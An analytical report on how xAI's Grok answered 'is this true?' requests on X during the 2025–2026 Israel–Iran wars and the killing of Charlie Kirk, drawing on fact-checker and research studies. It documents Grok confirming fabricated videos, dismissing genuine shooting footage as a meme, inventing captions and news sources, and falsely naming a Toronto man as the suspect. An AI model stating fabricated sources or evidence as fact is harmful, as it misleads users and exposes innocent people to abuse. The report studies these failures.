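# Grok's false claims about breaking news on X during three crises of 2025

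## How people on X use Grok to check news, and how often it is right

Grok is an AI chatbot from xAI, a company Elon Musk founded. On X, the social network Musk also owns, anyone can ask Grok a question by tagging @grok under a post, and it typically replies publicly within a minute or so. Many users ask it whether the news they see is true. In 2025 Grok gave false answers about three major events as they unfolded: the war between Israel and Iran in June, the killing of the American activist Charlie Kirk in September, and the attack at Bondi Beach in Sydney in December.

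A verification request is a post that tags @grok and asks whether another post, image or video is true or genuine. A false confirmation is an answer in which Grok calls a false claim true or a fabricated image genuine. A false denial is an answer in which Grok calls a true claim false or dismisses genuine footage as fake, staged or unrelated. A misidentification is an answer in which Grok attaches the wrong person, place or event to a real picture.

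### What happens when a user tags Grok

X users already had free access to Grok when it began answering public posts that tagged it. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) dates this change to 7 March 2025, and heise online's *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X* records a test of the function that same day. Reports of errors soon followed, in eNCA's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* during India's four-day conflict with Pakistan that May and in Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* after the Los Angeles protests in June.

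Users usually ask Grok to check a post by replying "@grok is this true?" Grok's answer appears beneath that reply, where anyone who opens the thread can see it. The median wait for an answer fell from 2.68 minutes in the spring of 2025 (Bobek and colleagues) to 59 seconds in January and February 2026 (Wack and Warren, *Fact-check?*, 2026). Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Grok in the Wild*, found that Grok replied to only about 62% of the posts that mentioned it between August and November 2025. Free users face tighter limits than paying ones, but xAI has not disclosed the exact limits.

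Besides its training data, Grok can draw on the thread above the question, other public X posts and the web. xAI's *Consumer FAQs* describe its searches of X and the web as real-time, and X explains on its help page that Grok decides whether to run them. An answer about an event one hour old may therefore rest on fresh search results or on no search at all. In a crisis, X posts are often the earliest material available, but they also include rumours, and Al Jazeera named Grok's reliance on them as one cause of its false answers.

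xAI has disclosed more about Grok's instructions than about its sources. In May 2025 the company promised to publish its system prompts, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives ahead of a user's message, as The Verge reported in *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*. The company's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, now under the name SpaceXAI, lists a public collection of prompts that includes those for the @grok account. Standing instructions cannot show which posts or pages Grok retrieved for one particular answer, though, and the answers themselves seldom do. In Wack and Warren's sample, 30.4% of answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred to unspecified reports or searches, and the remaining 9.8% offered a bare verdict.

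### How many people ask, and how few see the answer

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026), a preprint since revised several times and retitled, gives the largest count of verification requests. The September 2026 version, as Wack and Warren cite it, reports 1,555,275 English-language requests between February and September 2025 to Grok and to a bot on X from the AI search company Perplexity. In the February 2026 version, verification requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots.

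Other researchers found higher shares. Bobek and colleagues classed 17.8% of prompts to Grok as verification in a sample from the spring of 2025, and Mei and colleagues classed 21.7% of English-language interactions that autumn as fact-checking. Both teams used a language model to label the purpose of each exchange, but Mei and colleagues allowed several labels per exchange, so differing definitions probably explain part of the gap. Any of these shares amounts to a large number of requests. Mei and colleagues observed more than 7.1 million posts calling on Grok in the last seven days of August 2025, though use was unusually high that week, possibly because of a marketing video from the Grok account.

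Few people see most of Grok's replies. Bobek and colleagues found that the median reply had 44 impressions and no likes, reposts or replies. Mei and colleagues checked each reply after 48 hours and found that half had 20 views or fewer, while the posts that started the same conversations had a median of 39,304. This is partly because of the replies' position in the thread and partly because of timing. The typical request came 7.8 hours after the opening post, when most of the audience had moved on.

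The mean in the same data, however, was 147 views, about seven times the median, so a small number of replies drew far more attention than the rest. The original reply's view count also excludes people who see a false answer in a screenshot or quoted elsewhere.

### Agreement with professional fact-checkers

Renault and colleagues also ran the most direct test of accuracy. They hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts as true, false or uncertain, all of which Grok and Perplexity had both already answered. In the latest version of the preprint, again as Wack and Warren cite it, Grok-3's verdicts matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time.

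Grok's 42% rate of disagreement with fact-checkers is not an error rate, because the fact-checkers were not always right either. In about 41% of comparisons between two fact-checkers, they gave the same post different labels, so at least one was mistaken or the post had no clear answer. The count also treats "uncertain" against "false" as a disagreement, just like "true" against "false", although both "uncertain" and "false" would give a reader reason to doubt the post.

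A rough calculation shows how far agreement can fall below accuracy. Suppose each fact-checker picks the correct label with probability *p*, their mistakes are independent, and those mistakes are split evenly between the two wrong labels. Two fact-checkers then agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)²/2. An agreement rate of 59.3% gives a *p* of about 0.75, and on the same assumptions Grok's 57.9% agreement rate corresponds to an accuracy of about 73%. That 73% is a crude estimate, since people who consult the same sources will share some mistakes. The test itself shows only that, on these 188 posts, Grok matched a professional about as often as another professional did.

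Wack and Warren studied what kind of posts people doubt. They drew a 10% random sample of replies from January and February 2026 that tagged @grok and contained a phrase such as "is this true" or "fact-check this", for a total of 47,899 requests. After they excluded deleted posts and posts that were themselves replies, 29,294 questioned posts remained. They used another language model, Claude, to sort Grok's answers by verdict. Of the 19,042 posts that received a clear verdict, Grok rated 51.4% as true.

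As a check, Wack and Warren put 600 of the requests to a Perplexity model that searches the web. When it could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. These rates are much higher than 57.9%, but this is an easier test. As Wack and Warren point out, two language models that find the same misleading pages can both be wrong.

The chatbots' answers seem to leave people better informed on average. Renault and colleagues ran a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 people in the United States, in which reading the chatbots' fact-checks improved the accuracy of beliefs by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. Participants' responses split along party lines when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew that it came from Perplexity.

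### Why overall accuracy says little about crisis footage

Almost all of this evidence concerns written claims. In Wack and Warren's data, 89.8% of answered requests were about whether a stated fact was true, 4.6% were about whether a quotation was real, and only about 5% were about whether an image or video was authentic. The last figure may be too low, because the search phrases left out "is this real", a natural thing to ask about a video. Still, the category is so small that overall accuracy shows little about how well Grok judges images and video. If Grok got every one of those requests wrong but answered 80% of all others correctly, its overall accuracy would still be 76%.

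People ask Grok different questions in a crisis. Al Jazeera examined 434 replies that tagged Grok under a post by California Governor Gavin Newsom about the Los Angeles protests. In nearly 68% of them, users asked Grok either to confirm that Newsom's images were authentic or to provide more information. This figure covers only one post and combines two kinds of request, but it is far higher than 5%.

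Breaking-news clips are also harder to check than written claims. A web search will often find a page that settles a claim about a law or a statistic, but there may be no such page for a clip uploaded ten minutes ago. Checking the clip requires knowing where and when someone filmed it, or whether anyone filmed it at all, and the most readily available text is the disputed caption. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), from the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, found Grok inconsistent on this kind of material.

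In *Who gets Grokked the most?*, Mantzarlis (2026) likewise writes that Grok's assessments may be "more right than wrong at scale" but strongly advises against relying on a single answer about fast-moving news or conflict imagery. His examples include the Bondi Beach attack.

### What happens once a fact-check exists

If Grok gets new footage wrong because nobody has yet written anything reliable about it, its answers should improve once somebody does. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested this in a trial it reported in August 2026. From February, its reporters asked several chatbots a neutral question about each claim just before publishing their article on it, then asked again afterwards. Over the first five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after.

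Grok had a part in 23 of the 33 earlier errors, and 20 of those 23 involved an image or a video. In 13 of the 20, Grok wrongly confirmed that fabricated or edited material was real, such as an AI-generated picture of Jewish charity ambulances on fire in London. In the other seven, it misidentified what the material showed. For instance, it said that fires in Saudi Arabia and Glasgow were in Tel Aviv. Full Fact did not report how many questions Grok answered correctly, so these figures can't be used to calculate an error rate. Full Fact had also picked claims that were already misleading people.

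Grok's answers were better in the second round of questions, but not consistently. It corrected itself on the ambulances, citing Full Fact's article, and on a fake picture of a damaged aircraft window. But it still said that an AI-generated video of a cost-of-living protest and a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant were real, even after the fact-checks were published. It also stopped repeating an invented quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor.

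Full Fact tested Grok 4 through xAI's developer interface, which may behave differently from the public @grok account. In the February 2026 version of their preprint, Renault and colleagues found that Grok models agreed with fact-checkers more often through that interface than the @grok account did. Full Fact's trial is therefore only suggestive of how @grok performs.

ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) examined a year of Grok's replies on X that mentioned Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service. During the 2026 war in the Middle East, Grok sometimes missed manipulated material and at other times answered correctly and cited professional fact-checkers. Grok evidently can draw on professional fact-checks, but these are rarely finished in the first hours of a crisis.

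### Community Notes, the slower correction

Community Notes, X's other system for correcting posts, works on almost opposite principles to Grok. Users who enrol can write a short correction to any post and mark the post as misleading or not misleading. Other contributors rate the note, and a scoring program estimates how much of its support comes from people who usually think alike. X displays the note only if enough raters who normally disagree find it helpful. Columbia Journalism Review found that most notes are never displayed. Software now does much of the writing. DiResta (2026) reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that six AI note writers run by X dominate the program.

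Posts that people ask Grok about usually get a note late or not at all. Wack and Warren found notes under only 968 of the 29,294 posts that users had asked about, or 3.3%. Many of the others were accurate and needed no correction, but even among posts that Grok had called false, only 7.0% had a note. When a note did appear, it came a median of 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok. Only 5.7% of the 968 posts had a visible note before anyone asked Grok about them.

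Grok may also be drawing people away from Community Notes, which is slower. In a working paper described by Indicator, a publication on digital deception, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou projected participation in Community Notes from the three months before Grok's arrival. In the three months after it, the numbers of requests, contributors, notes and ratings were all lower than projected. This comparison cannot rule out other causes, and Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more Grok prompts were no more or less likely to end up with a helpful note.

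When Grok calls a genuine video fake, Community Notes cannot show under the video that it is real, because X's rules allow a displayed note to say that a post is misleading but not that it is accurate. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes vouching for posts in Wack and Warren's sample. Raters marked these as helpful more often than they did critical notes, but X displayed none of them.

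## The Israel–Iran war of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the two countries traded strikes for twelve days. AI-generated clips of ruined cities spread on X alongside real footage and old clips from other wars, and many users tagged Grok to ask which were real. The fullest account of Grok's answers comes from DFRLab, which studied the first days of the war, before the United States joined.

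### What DFRLab counted

DFRLab used Meltwater Explore, a social media monitoring tool, to collect about 450,000 posts that Grok published in English, Arabic and Spanish from 12 to 15 June. Its researchers then used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, to help identify the posts about the conflict. The model flagged direct references, such as those to a particular strike, and indirect ones, such as mentions of Hezbollah or coded talk of escalation. That left almost 130,000 posts, about 29% of the collection.

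The researchers then used a topic model, a statistical method, to group these posts by similarity of content. The largest topic, misinformation and verification, contained nearly half of the posts, including replies about fake videos, recycled footage and unverified claims. Smaller topics included Israel's strikes on nuclear sites and commanders, Iran's missile attacks, casualties and diplomacy.

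None of these steps tested whether a post was right. A reply that correctly called a video fake and a reply that wrongly called it real would both fall under misinformation and verification. The topic model shows that Grok published roughly 65,000 posts on the subject in four days, but not how many of them were wrong. DFRLab's evidence of errors comes from close reading of much smaller sets of replies, all to a few widely seen posts and accounts. The study's subtitle obscures this difference by saying that an analysis of over 100,000 posts revealed Grok's inaccurate answers.

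Some press accounts described DFRLab's data inaccurately. NPR's *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts* (2025) describes the data as posts by users who tagged Grok. Jones's Euronews article, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot struggled to fact-check Israel-Iran war, report says*, correctly describes the data as Grok's own posts but puts the share about verification at around a third. DFRLab's collection contains only Grok's replies, so it doesn't show what users asked, including the requests that Grok never answered.

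### One fake airport and 312 replies

DFRLab closely examined one AI-generated video that looked like a newscast, with narration in Azeri over drone footage of a bombed-out airport. The man who posted it presented the airport as Ben Gurion, near Tel Aviv, denied that the video was AI-generated and challenged other users to check it with Grok. He tagged Grok himself, and Grok called the video "likely fabricated". The video drew more than 6.8 million views, and users kept tagging Grok under it, 353 times in all. Grok replied 312 times.

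Grok gave incompatible answers to similar questions, sometimes within the same minute. In one reply that NPR quotes, Grok said the video "likely shows real damage", and in another that it was "likely not authentic". Some replies attributed the damage to a missile that the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, had fired at Ben Gurion on 4 May. Others placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Jones quotes one that named Mehrabad airport in Tehran and attributed the damage to Israeli airstrikes on 13 June.

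Grok also invented evidence for these answers. Its replies quoted text in the video as "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", when the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic. An invented caption is worse than an unsupported guess because it looks like an observation, and a user who does not read Arabic cannot easily check it.

Before a Community Note appeared under the video, 31% of Grok's replies falsely confirmed that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. The figure rises to 34% if it includes replies that confirmed the damage but placed it at another airport. DFRLab does not give the number of replies that came before the note, but at least 67 came after it, so the 34% represents at most about 83 false confirmations.

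Most of the early replies did not confirm the video. But a user who saw only one reply could not tell from it how another might differ. If each reply had an independent 34% chance of confirming the video, there was about a 45% chance that, of two users who asked separately, one would get a confirmation and the other would not. Anyone who saw both replies would have had reason to distrust Grok.

### After the note appeared

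The earliest screenshot showing the note dates from 2:39 p.m. US Eastern time. Grok began citing the note at 2:40 and went on to cite it 67 times as evidence that the video was inauthentic. Grok's accuracy improved over this period, though in some replies it still called the footage real.

The note very probably caused much of the improvement in Grok's replies, because Grok named it as its source within a minute. Other changes, such as debunkings posted elsewhere at about the same time, could also have contributed. The size of the improvement is less clear because DFRLab gives no error rate for the later replies.

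Wack and Warren found that X displays notes under only a small share of the posts that users ask Grok about.

### True reports and a false conclusion

Grok had no note to rely on when users asked about another AI-generated video, which showed buildings collapsing after a supposed Iranian strike on Tel Aviv. It told several users that the video appeared to be real, based on current reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. DFRLab judged those reports accurate but incomplete.

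The reports could support the claim that Iran was firing missiles at Israel, but they could not show that this particular clip was filmed there. A real attack makes both genuine and fabricated videos more likely, because it gives people on the spot something to film and others a reason to fake footage. To tell them apart, a checker needs evidence about the clip itself, such as an earlier upload, a building that matches a known street, or visual flaws typical of AI generation.

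Euroverify, the fact-checking unit of Euronews, found more errors that fit this explanation. Jones reports that Grok confirmed three other AI-generated videos as real and linked them to an attack on Iran's Arak nuclear plant and to strikes on the port of Haifa and the Weizmann Institute in Rehovot. Grok also misidentified genuine footage, saying that festival-goers in France were Israelis fleeing into Egypt and that an explosion in Malaysia was an Iranian missile hitting Tel Aviv. In each case it linked the clip to the war people were discussing at the time. The replies alone do not show whether it did so because of news reports, the caption or the wording of the question.

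Other chatbots had similar trouble with images. When NPR gave ChatGPT and Google's Gemini an image that was not from the war, both correctly identified it as unrelated but attributed it to the wrong military operation. Anthropic's Claude replied that it could not authenticate the material either way.

### Official accounts and a rumour about a general

Users also asked Grok who was behind certain accounts. One of these, Daily Iran Military, had an official-sounding name and a blue checkmark, which X now gives to paying subscribers. Its profile carried the label "Commentary account". Grok called it the official account of Iran's military in one reply and said it was not in another.

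DFRLab also found that Grok gave inconsistent replies about an Arabic-language account with an official-looking name. Grok told one user that it was not an official Iranian government account and another that it was "tied to Iran's government". This example is weaker than the first, since an account can have ties to a government without being official, but the two replies would still give readers quite different impressions of how far to trust the account.

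Grok did much better with a rumour about Esmail Qaani, an Iranian general. A post on 13 June claimed that Qaani was an Israeli asset and was safe in Israel. Its author had made the same post earlier as an April Fool's joke, but this time it drew more than four million views. In all of the more than 170 replies about the claim that DFRLab examined, Grok said it could not verify it.

Grok was evidently able to withhold a verdict consistently during the war. It is uncertain why it did so with the Qaani claim but not with the airport video. One plausible reason is that the Qaani claim was a written statement about a named person, so a search would have found either a report that he was in Israel or no such report. For the airport video, Grok could build a confident answer from facts about a real war, a real airport and a real missile strike the month before.

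### The Chinese cargo planes

Written claims could also mislead Grok. On 14 June anonymous accounts on X posted a screenshot from the flight-tracking website Flightradar24 as proof that a Chinese cargo plane had switched off its transponder, the device that signals an aircraft's position, and flown secretly to Iran. The route in the screenshot belonged to Cargolux, a Luxembourg airline in which a Chinese state airline has a minority stake. In *False Claim that China is Supporting Iran in the War*, Lin checked the flight histories for NewsGuard, a US company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, and found that none of the flights had landed in Iran or entered its airspace. Flightradar24 explained that it had lost the plane's data and that the screenshot showed only a temporary estimate of the route.

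On 20 June NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots whether Flightradar24 data showed that China had sent cargo planes with military aid to Iran. Six repeated the claim as fact: DeepSeek, Meta AI, Gemini, Mistral, Pi and You.com. Grok was also tested, according to NewsGuard's *June 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), but was not one of the six.

But Grok's account on X had already endorsed the story. Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, quote a reply in which Grok treated the landing as fact and said it "suggests a secretive operation, likely involving military equipment or sanctioned goods". Perplexity's account on X also called the claim true.

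Talbot and Olson attribute the chatbots' errors largely to the press. The Telegraph reported the claim on 17 June and other outlets followed, which filled search results with apparent confirmation. That may well explain the answers of 20 June, but not Grok's reply on X, which the time stamp in the post's ID dates to 15 June, two days before The Telegraph's article. Grok probably had little more to go on then than the rumour spreading on X. It did better on 20 June, perhaps because five more days had passed or because NewsGuard asked a more careful question, but one question is not enough to tell which.

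The story was one of several in NewsGuard's audit for June. Across 330 responses, the 11 chatbots repeated false claims 28.5% of the time and gave no answer 11.5% of the time. NewsGuard adds these together into a "fail rate" of 40%, which covers all 11 chatbots, not Grok alone. Under this method, Grok's 170 cautious replies about General Qaani might have counted as failures, although saying that nobody can yet confirm a claim is often the best answer available in the first days of a war.

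### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and people again turned to Grok. *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*, an article by Ireland's public broadcaster RTÉ, reports 1.8 million mentions of Grok that day, compared with a daily average of 1.27 million.

Some of the worst confusion concerned a first-day strike on a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, that killed at least 160 people, most of them children. *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* (Chandra, 2026) follows Grok's replies about one video of the aftermath. Within 24 hours, Grok attributed it to a 2014 attack in Peshawar, Pakistan, then to a 2021 attack in Kabul, and finally, correctly, to Minab. When a user asked for proof of the Peshawar answer, Grok linked to an old NBC News broadcast whose footage looked nothing like the video. The European Broadcasting Union's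 *AI on the frontlines* cites Spanish fact-checkers who found that Grok repeated the mistake about a real image of the school for hours and called news reports about it a hoax.

On 5 March, after these errors had become public, Musk encouraged X users to use Grok to "fact check and ask questions about any post". RTÉ found that Grok made the same kinds of mistakes in the days that followed. On 8 March a Turkish-language account posted a video of a large fire at Glasgow's Central Station and claimed that it showed Tel Aviv after an Iranian missile attack. In a reply since deleted, Grok agreed that the building was in Tel Aviv and said the scene was consistent with reports of missile debris. It later said the footage showed a residential fire in Tel Aviv in 2024. Grok also named Tel Aviv when Full Fact (2026) tested it, so the error was not confined to one conversation on X.

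After Israeli strikes on Tehran, a genuine video showed fire burning along the drainage channels of a city street. Grok said the footage was of the Skirball Fire, a 2017 wildfire in Los Angeles. Users added notes to Grok's reply and sent it footage of the 2017 fire for comparison. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, told it to revise its answer in light of the Community Note. Grok replied that it had rechecked reports from the BBC, Al Jazeera and AP. It acknowledged that the strikes on Tehran had happened but still said the video was from California.

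In June 2025, Grok began citing a note within about a minute of its appearing. In the Tehran case nine months later, Grok did not change its answer despite a note, contrary footage and an instruction from a senior X executive. The cases differ because the earlier note identified a fake, while the later one confirmed that a video was real, and Grok may also have been running on a different model. Still, the Tehran case shows that a note does not reliably correct Grok.

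Grok's answer could also depend on how a question was worded. ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it* (2026) describes an AI-generated video of missiles raining down. When asked in English, Grok called it real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel and gave a date, but when asked in Arabic, it said the video was unrelated to Iran and linked it to Gaza. Alex Mahadevan, who directs the media literacy project MediaWise, told ASL19 that Grok guesses what an image shows based partly on the words of the question. Most people ask something close to "Is this real?", but he advised users to ask Grok to describe what is visible instead.

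All these errors resemble those of June 2025, so the problem had not gone away by March 2026. It is unclear whether such errors had become more or less common, because reporters and fact-checkers collected these replies for being wrong, and none of them counted how often Grok answered similar questions correctly. Grok's heavier use would also have produced more errors even if its accuracy had stayed the same.

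A later test gives some idea of how chatbots as a group handled written claims. In July 2026, for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots, including Grok, 30 questions about false stories from Russia, China and Iran. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. The article gives no separate result for Grok, and many of the stories had been circulating for months, so fact-checkers had had time to address them.

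ASL19 reached a more mixed view of Grok in its later study of replies that mentioned the fact-checkers at Factnameh. Grok mentioned Factnameh three times on 27 February, 147 times the next day, when the war began, and 214 times on 1 March. By 8 April the total had reached 560, in 17 languages. Factnameh had started checking the Minab footage within hours of the strike and traced key videos to the school, and Grok repeatedly cited these findings. In the first two days of the war, some of Grok's replies therefore cited professional fact-checkers to confirm that footage from the school was genuine, while others wrongly attributed such footage to Pakistan or Afghanistan.

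The study shows that Grok can find and use a specialist fact-check almost as soon as it appears, even in the opening days of a war. It cannot show how often Grok does so, because ASL19 looked only at replies that named Factnameh. This excludes replies in which Grok missed a relevant fact-check or used one without credit. The 560 mentions are also very few compared with the 1.8 million times users mentioned Grok on the first day of the war alone.

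## The killing of Charlie Kirk, September 2025

Grok dismissed genuine videos of Kirk's killing as a joke. Three months earlier, most of its documented errors about the Israel–Iran war had been of the opposite kind, lending support to footage that was fabricated or came from somewhere else.

Charlie Kirk, a 31-year-old conservative activist who co-founded the youth organisation Turning Point USA, was speaking at Utah Valley University on 10 September 2025 when someone shot him in the neck. Videos of the shooting spread on X immediately. President Donald Trump announced Kirk's death on social media the same day (Abels and Sanders, 2025, *Charlie Kirk is dead after being shot at a Utah college event*). Police detained two people on the first day and released both. The FBI published photographs of a "person of interest" on the second day, and Utah's governor named Tyler Robinson, 22, as the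 suspect on the third. Robinson has pleaded not guilty, and jury selection will begin in June 2028, according to *Charlie Kirk update* (Miller, 2026).

Users asked Grok whether Kirk was dead and who had shot him, and it got both wrong. The first question had a clear answer within the day, but the second had no public answer until 12 September.

### The "meme edit" replies

Engadget's *Grok claimed the Charlie Kirk assassination video was a 'meme edit'* describes an exchange that began shortly after the videos appeared, when a user asked Grok whether Kirk could have survived. Grok replied that Kirk "takes the roast in stride" and "survives this one easily". Another user objected that a bullet had hit Kirk in the neck, and Grok answered that the clip was a meme video with edited effects, "not a real event". When a user challenged it again, Grok wrote that "the video is a meme edit" and that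 Kirk was "fine and active as ever".

The first reply would make some sense as an answer about a hostile audience, since Kirk was known for debating students on campuses. The later ones may have followed from it, since the thread now contained Grok's own statement that Kirk was fine. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Grok made similar claims in other conversations that day. In one reply, quoted in NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI 'Fact Checks' Spread False Claims* (2025), it called the video satire "from a sarcasm account". Even if the account usually posted jokes, that would be weak evidence that the video was satire, since many other accounts were posting it too.

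Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who specialises in manipulated images, analysed several of the videos and found "no evidence of manipulation or tampering". The Star's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination* reports that he had also seen some AI-generated videos. Caution about any single clip was therefore reasonable, but Grok had gone further and told users that nobody had been hurt.

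Farid's work did change Grok's answer about a related video. After the killing, Trump published an address from the Oval Office, and a glitch led many viewers to suspect a deepfake. Grok at first said the address could be fake. It later cited an analysis by Farid and attributed the glitch to editing that blends two takes, according to EBU Spotlight's *Trump video glitch triggers deepfake claims and health concerns* (2025). As with the airport video in June, Grok's answer improved once it had a source about that particular clip.

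On the morning after the shooting, Engadget found Grok accepting that Kirk was dead while still referring to a "meme video" that it called "unrelated". The technology site Futurism quotes another reply from that morning, in which Grok said Kirk was "alive and active as of today". Futurism describes this as a reversal, because Grok had already acknowledged the official confirmation of his death. But the replies went to different users, so Grok was probably giving both answers at once.

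### How Michael Mallinson became a suspect

One of the men police detained and released was bald and wore glasses, and videos of officers leading him away circulated widely. So did a photograph of Michael Mallinson, a 77-year-old retired banker in Toronto who is also bald and wears glasses.

The New York Times traced the rumour that Mallinson was the killer to an X account called Fox 11 Reno, in a report that The Salt Lake Tribune reprinted as *Canadian man falsely named as Charlie Kirk's shooter on social media* (2025). The account had no connection to the Fox affiliate in Nevada. It apparently existed to make advertising money by drawing visitors to a fake news website. Until late 2024 it had posted only in Spanish, under another name.

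As users repeated the story, they credited it to more authoritative sources. Some credited "Fox". *Fact-checking false claims about shooter's identity in Charlie Kirk shooting* (Abels, Tuquero and Briceño, 2025) found that one post, with more than 992,000 views, credited Fox News. Another post claimed that the authorities had confirmed the story.

Grok told one user who asked about the rumour that Mallinson was the alleged suspect, citing "verified reports from CNN, NYT, and Fox News". NewsGuard found that none of the three had reported this. Grok could have picked up the mention of Fox News from users' posts, but the posts that fact-checkers preserved don't mention CNN or The New York Times, so Grok may well have added those two itself. It also said that the photograph appeared to show Mallinson at the scene, confusing him with another man.

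A search could have found better information the same day. The fact-checking site Lead Stories published Schenk's *Viral 'Michael Mallinson' Photo Does NOT Match Image of Charlie Kirk Shooting Suspect* (2025) on 10 September. Schenk noticed that the detained man had a chin dimple that Mallinson lacked, and found a LinkedIn profile that placed Mallinson in Toronto.

Some of Grok's other replies called the rumour unconfirmed or discredited. Superpunch's blog post *Grok says that videos of Charlie Kirk being shot are memes* (2025) preserves one that described the claim as "unverified and disputed". Yet even that reply falsely stated as fact that Mallinson was "a registered Democrat from Utah". The false label remains in the AI Incident Database, which catalogues harms involving AI systems. Its entry on the case, *Incident 1205*, calls him a "Utah Democrat".

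Mallinson learned of the rumour when his daughter rang in a panic and begged him to delete his social media accounts. Strangers were calling him a "savage", and his daughter received abuse too. He reported this to the police and deleted the accounts, losing contacts he had made around the world as volunteer president of an arthritis patients' association. CHCH's *Toronto man fights fake news that he shot U.S. influencer Charlie Kirk* reports that posts with his face were still up 24 hours later. "That stuff stays on social media forever," he said in TRT Balkan's *Charlie Kirk shooting sparks false accusations, victims fear retaliation* (2025).

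Grok was probably not the main cause of this. Thousands of posts named Mallinson, and one of them drew nearly three million views. But Grok falsely confirmed the claim to people who had stopped to check, and they may have been readier to believe it than another anonymous post. S. Shyam Sundar, director of Penn State University's Center for Socially Responsible Artificial Intelligence, told CBS News that people tend to see machines as free of partisan motives and often trust them more than "the random human" (*AI fuels false claims after Charlie Kirk's death*, 2025). This may be less true of Grok, because Renault and colleagues found a partisan split in responses to its fact-checks.

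### What CBS News counted

CBS News found 10 posts in which Grok named the wrong suspect before the authorities released Robinson's name. It also found a dozen posts from the day after the killing in which Grok said Kirk was alive. Other replies gave the wrong date for the killing or said reports of Kirk's death "remain conflicting". Grok also called the FBI's reward offer a "hoax", although the bureau was offering $100,000, as The Washington Times (2025) reported.

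After the governor named Robinson, Grok gave contradictory answers about his politics, which were already the subject of a partisan fight. It described him as a registered Republican in one reply and as a nonpartisan voter in others. Voter records list him with no party, so the second description was correct.

Like Full Fact's figures, these are counts of examples, not an error rate. CBS News does not report how many replies its journalists examined, and nobody has published the number of Grok's replies about the killing. Twelve false statements that Kirk was alive would be 1.2% of a thousand relevant replies but 0.012% of a hundred thousand. The journalists may also have missed many others. The twelve examples do show that Grok was still making this error long after the facts were public.

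Grok eventually posted a reply stating that it had named the wrong suspect. CBS News found that posts with the wrong man's name and face were already circulating by then. Futurism reported that Grok's replies about Mallinson seemed to have disappeared, but that those claiming Kirk had survived were still on X at the time of publication.

### The "enhanced" photographs

On 11 September, several people asked Grok to sharpen the FBI's blurred security-camera photographs. It produced images of a different person, according to PolitiFact's *Image altered by AI led to false claims about shooter*. The flag and eagle on the man's shirt in the original photographs became a white patch with random shapes. When one user asked for better quality, Grok returned an image of a man who looked like Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela.

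The Washington County Sheriff's Office in Utah posted one of these images on Facebook, with Grok's watermark still on it, and called it a "much clearer image of the suspect". FOX 13 News' *Stop sharing fake, AI-generated photos of Charlie Kirk shooting suspect* reports more than 1,000 shares. The picture included a wristwatch that appears in none of the FBI's photographs. The office added a warning that the image appeared to be AI-enhanced but refused to delete the post, saying that government agencies are discouraged from doing so. Jim Bueermann, a former police chief, told the station that such images hamper an investigation because they lead people to look for someone other than the suspect.

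After the police released Robinson's mugshot, users compared it with the altered image, pointed to differences in the ears, mouth and face, and concluded that the FBI had arrested the wrong man. Fact-checkers at the German broadcaster DW traced these theories to the altered image in *AI image of Kirk shooter fuels conspiracy* (2025). They also made a similar picture with ChatGPT, so the problem is not limited to Grok. An image generator cannot recover detail that a blurred photograph lacks and can only invent something plausible.

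### How Perplexity, Google and X responded

Perplexity's bot on X made much the same mistake about Kirk's death. It first told a user that Kirk had died. When the user asked how gun reform could have saved him, the bot replied that its earlier statement was misinformation and Kirk was alive, according to Mashable's *Charlie Kirk's death shows limits of AI chatbots for breaking news* (2025). In another post it called the shooting a "hypothetical scenario", and it also suggested that a White House statement on the death was fabricated.

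One of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above some search results, wrongly identified Hunter Kozak, the last person to ask Kirk a question, as the FBI's person of interest. Another falsely claimed that Kirk had been on a Ukrainian blacklist, and pro-Kremlin sources cited the summary as proof. NewsGuard searched the list and did not find his name.

Perplexity told reporters that it "never claims to be 100% accurate" and that the bot lacked recent improvements to its technology. It withdrew the bot from X. Google admitted to reporters that the summary about the blacklist broke its policies and promised to act. The false statement about Kozak was gone by the next morning. Google also said that the vast majority of such searches gave accurate answers, but it offered no figures.

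X did not reply to CBS News, The New York Times or NewsGuard, and neither X nor xAI immediately answered Engadget. After the Bondi Beach attack three months later, xAI sent journalists an automated reply. Perplexity withdrew its bot from X, which prevented further errors there, while Grok kept answering. The companies' responses do not show whose product was more accurate.

### Predicted text, unreliable posts and missing searches

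Sundar said the errors occurred because chatbots work out "the most likely next word or next passage" and do not check facts. He added that if enough people online were questioning Kirk's death, a chatbot might pick up on that.

This fits the invented sourcing well. Answers about breaking news very often begin with a reference to major outlets, so a system that produces likely text may supply their names whether or not it has read their coverage. One false answer from Grok cited CNN, The New York Times and Fox News as having identified Mallinson, which they had not. Another cited the same three outlets as showing no sign of Kirk's death, although all of them were covering it.

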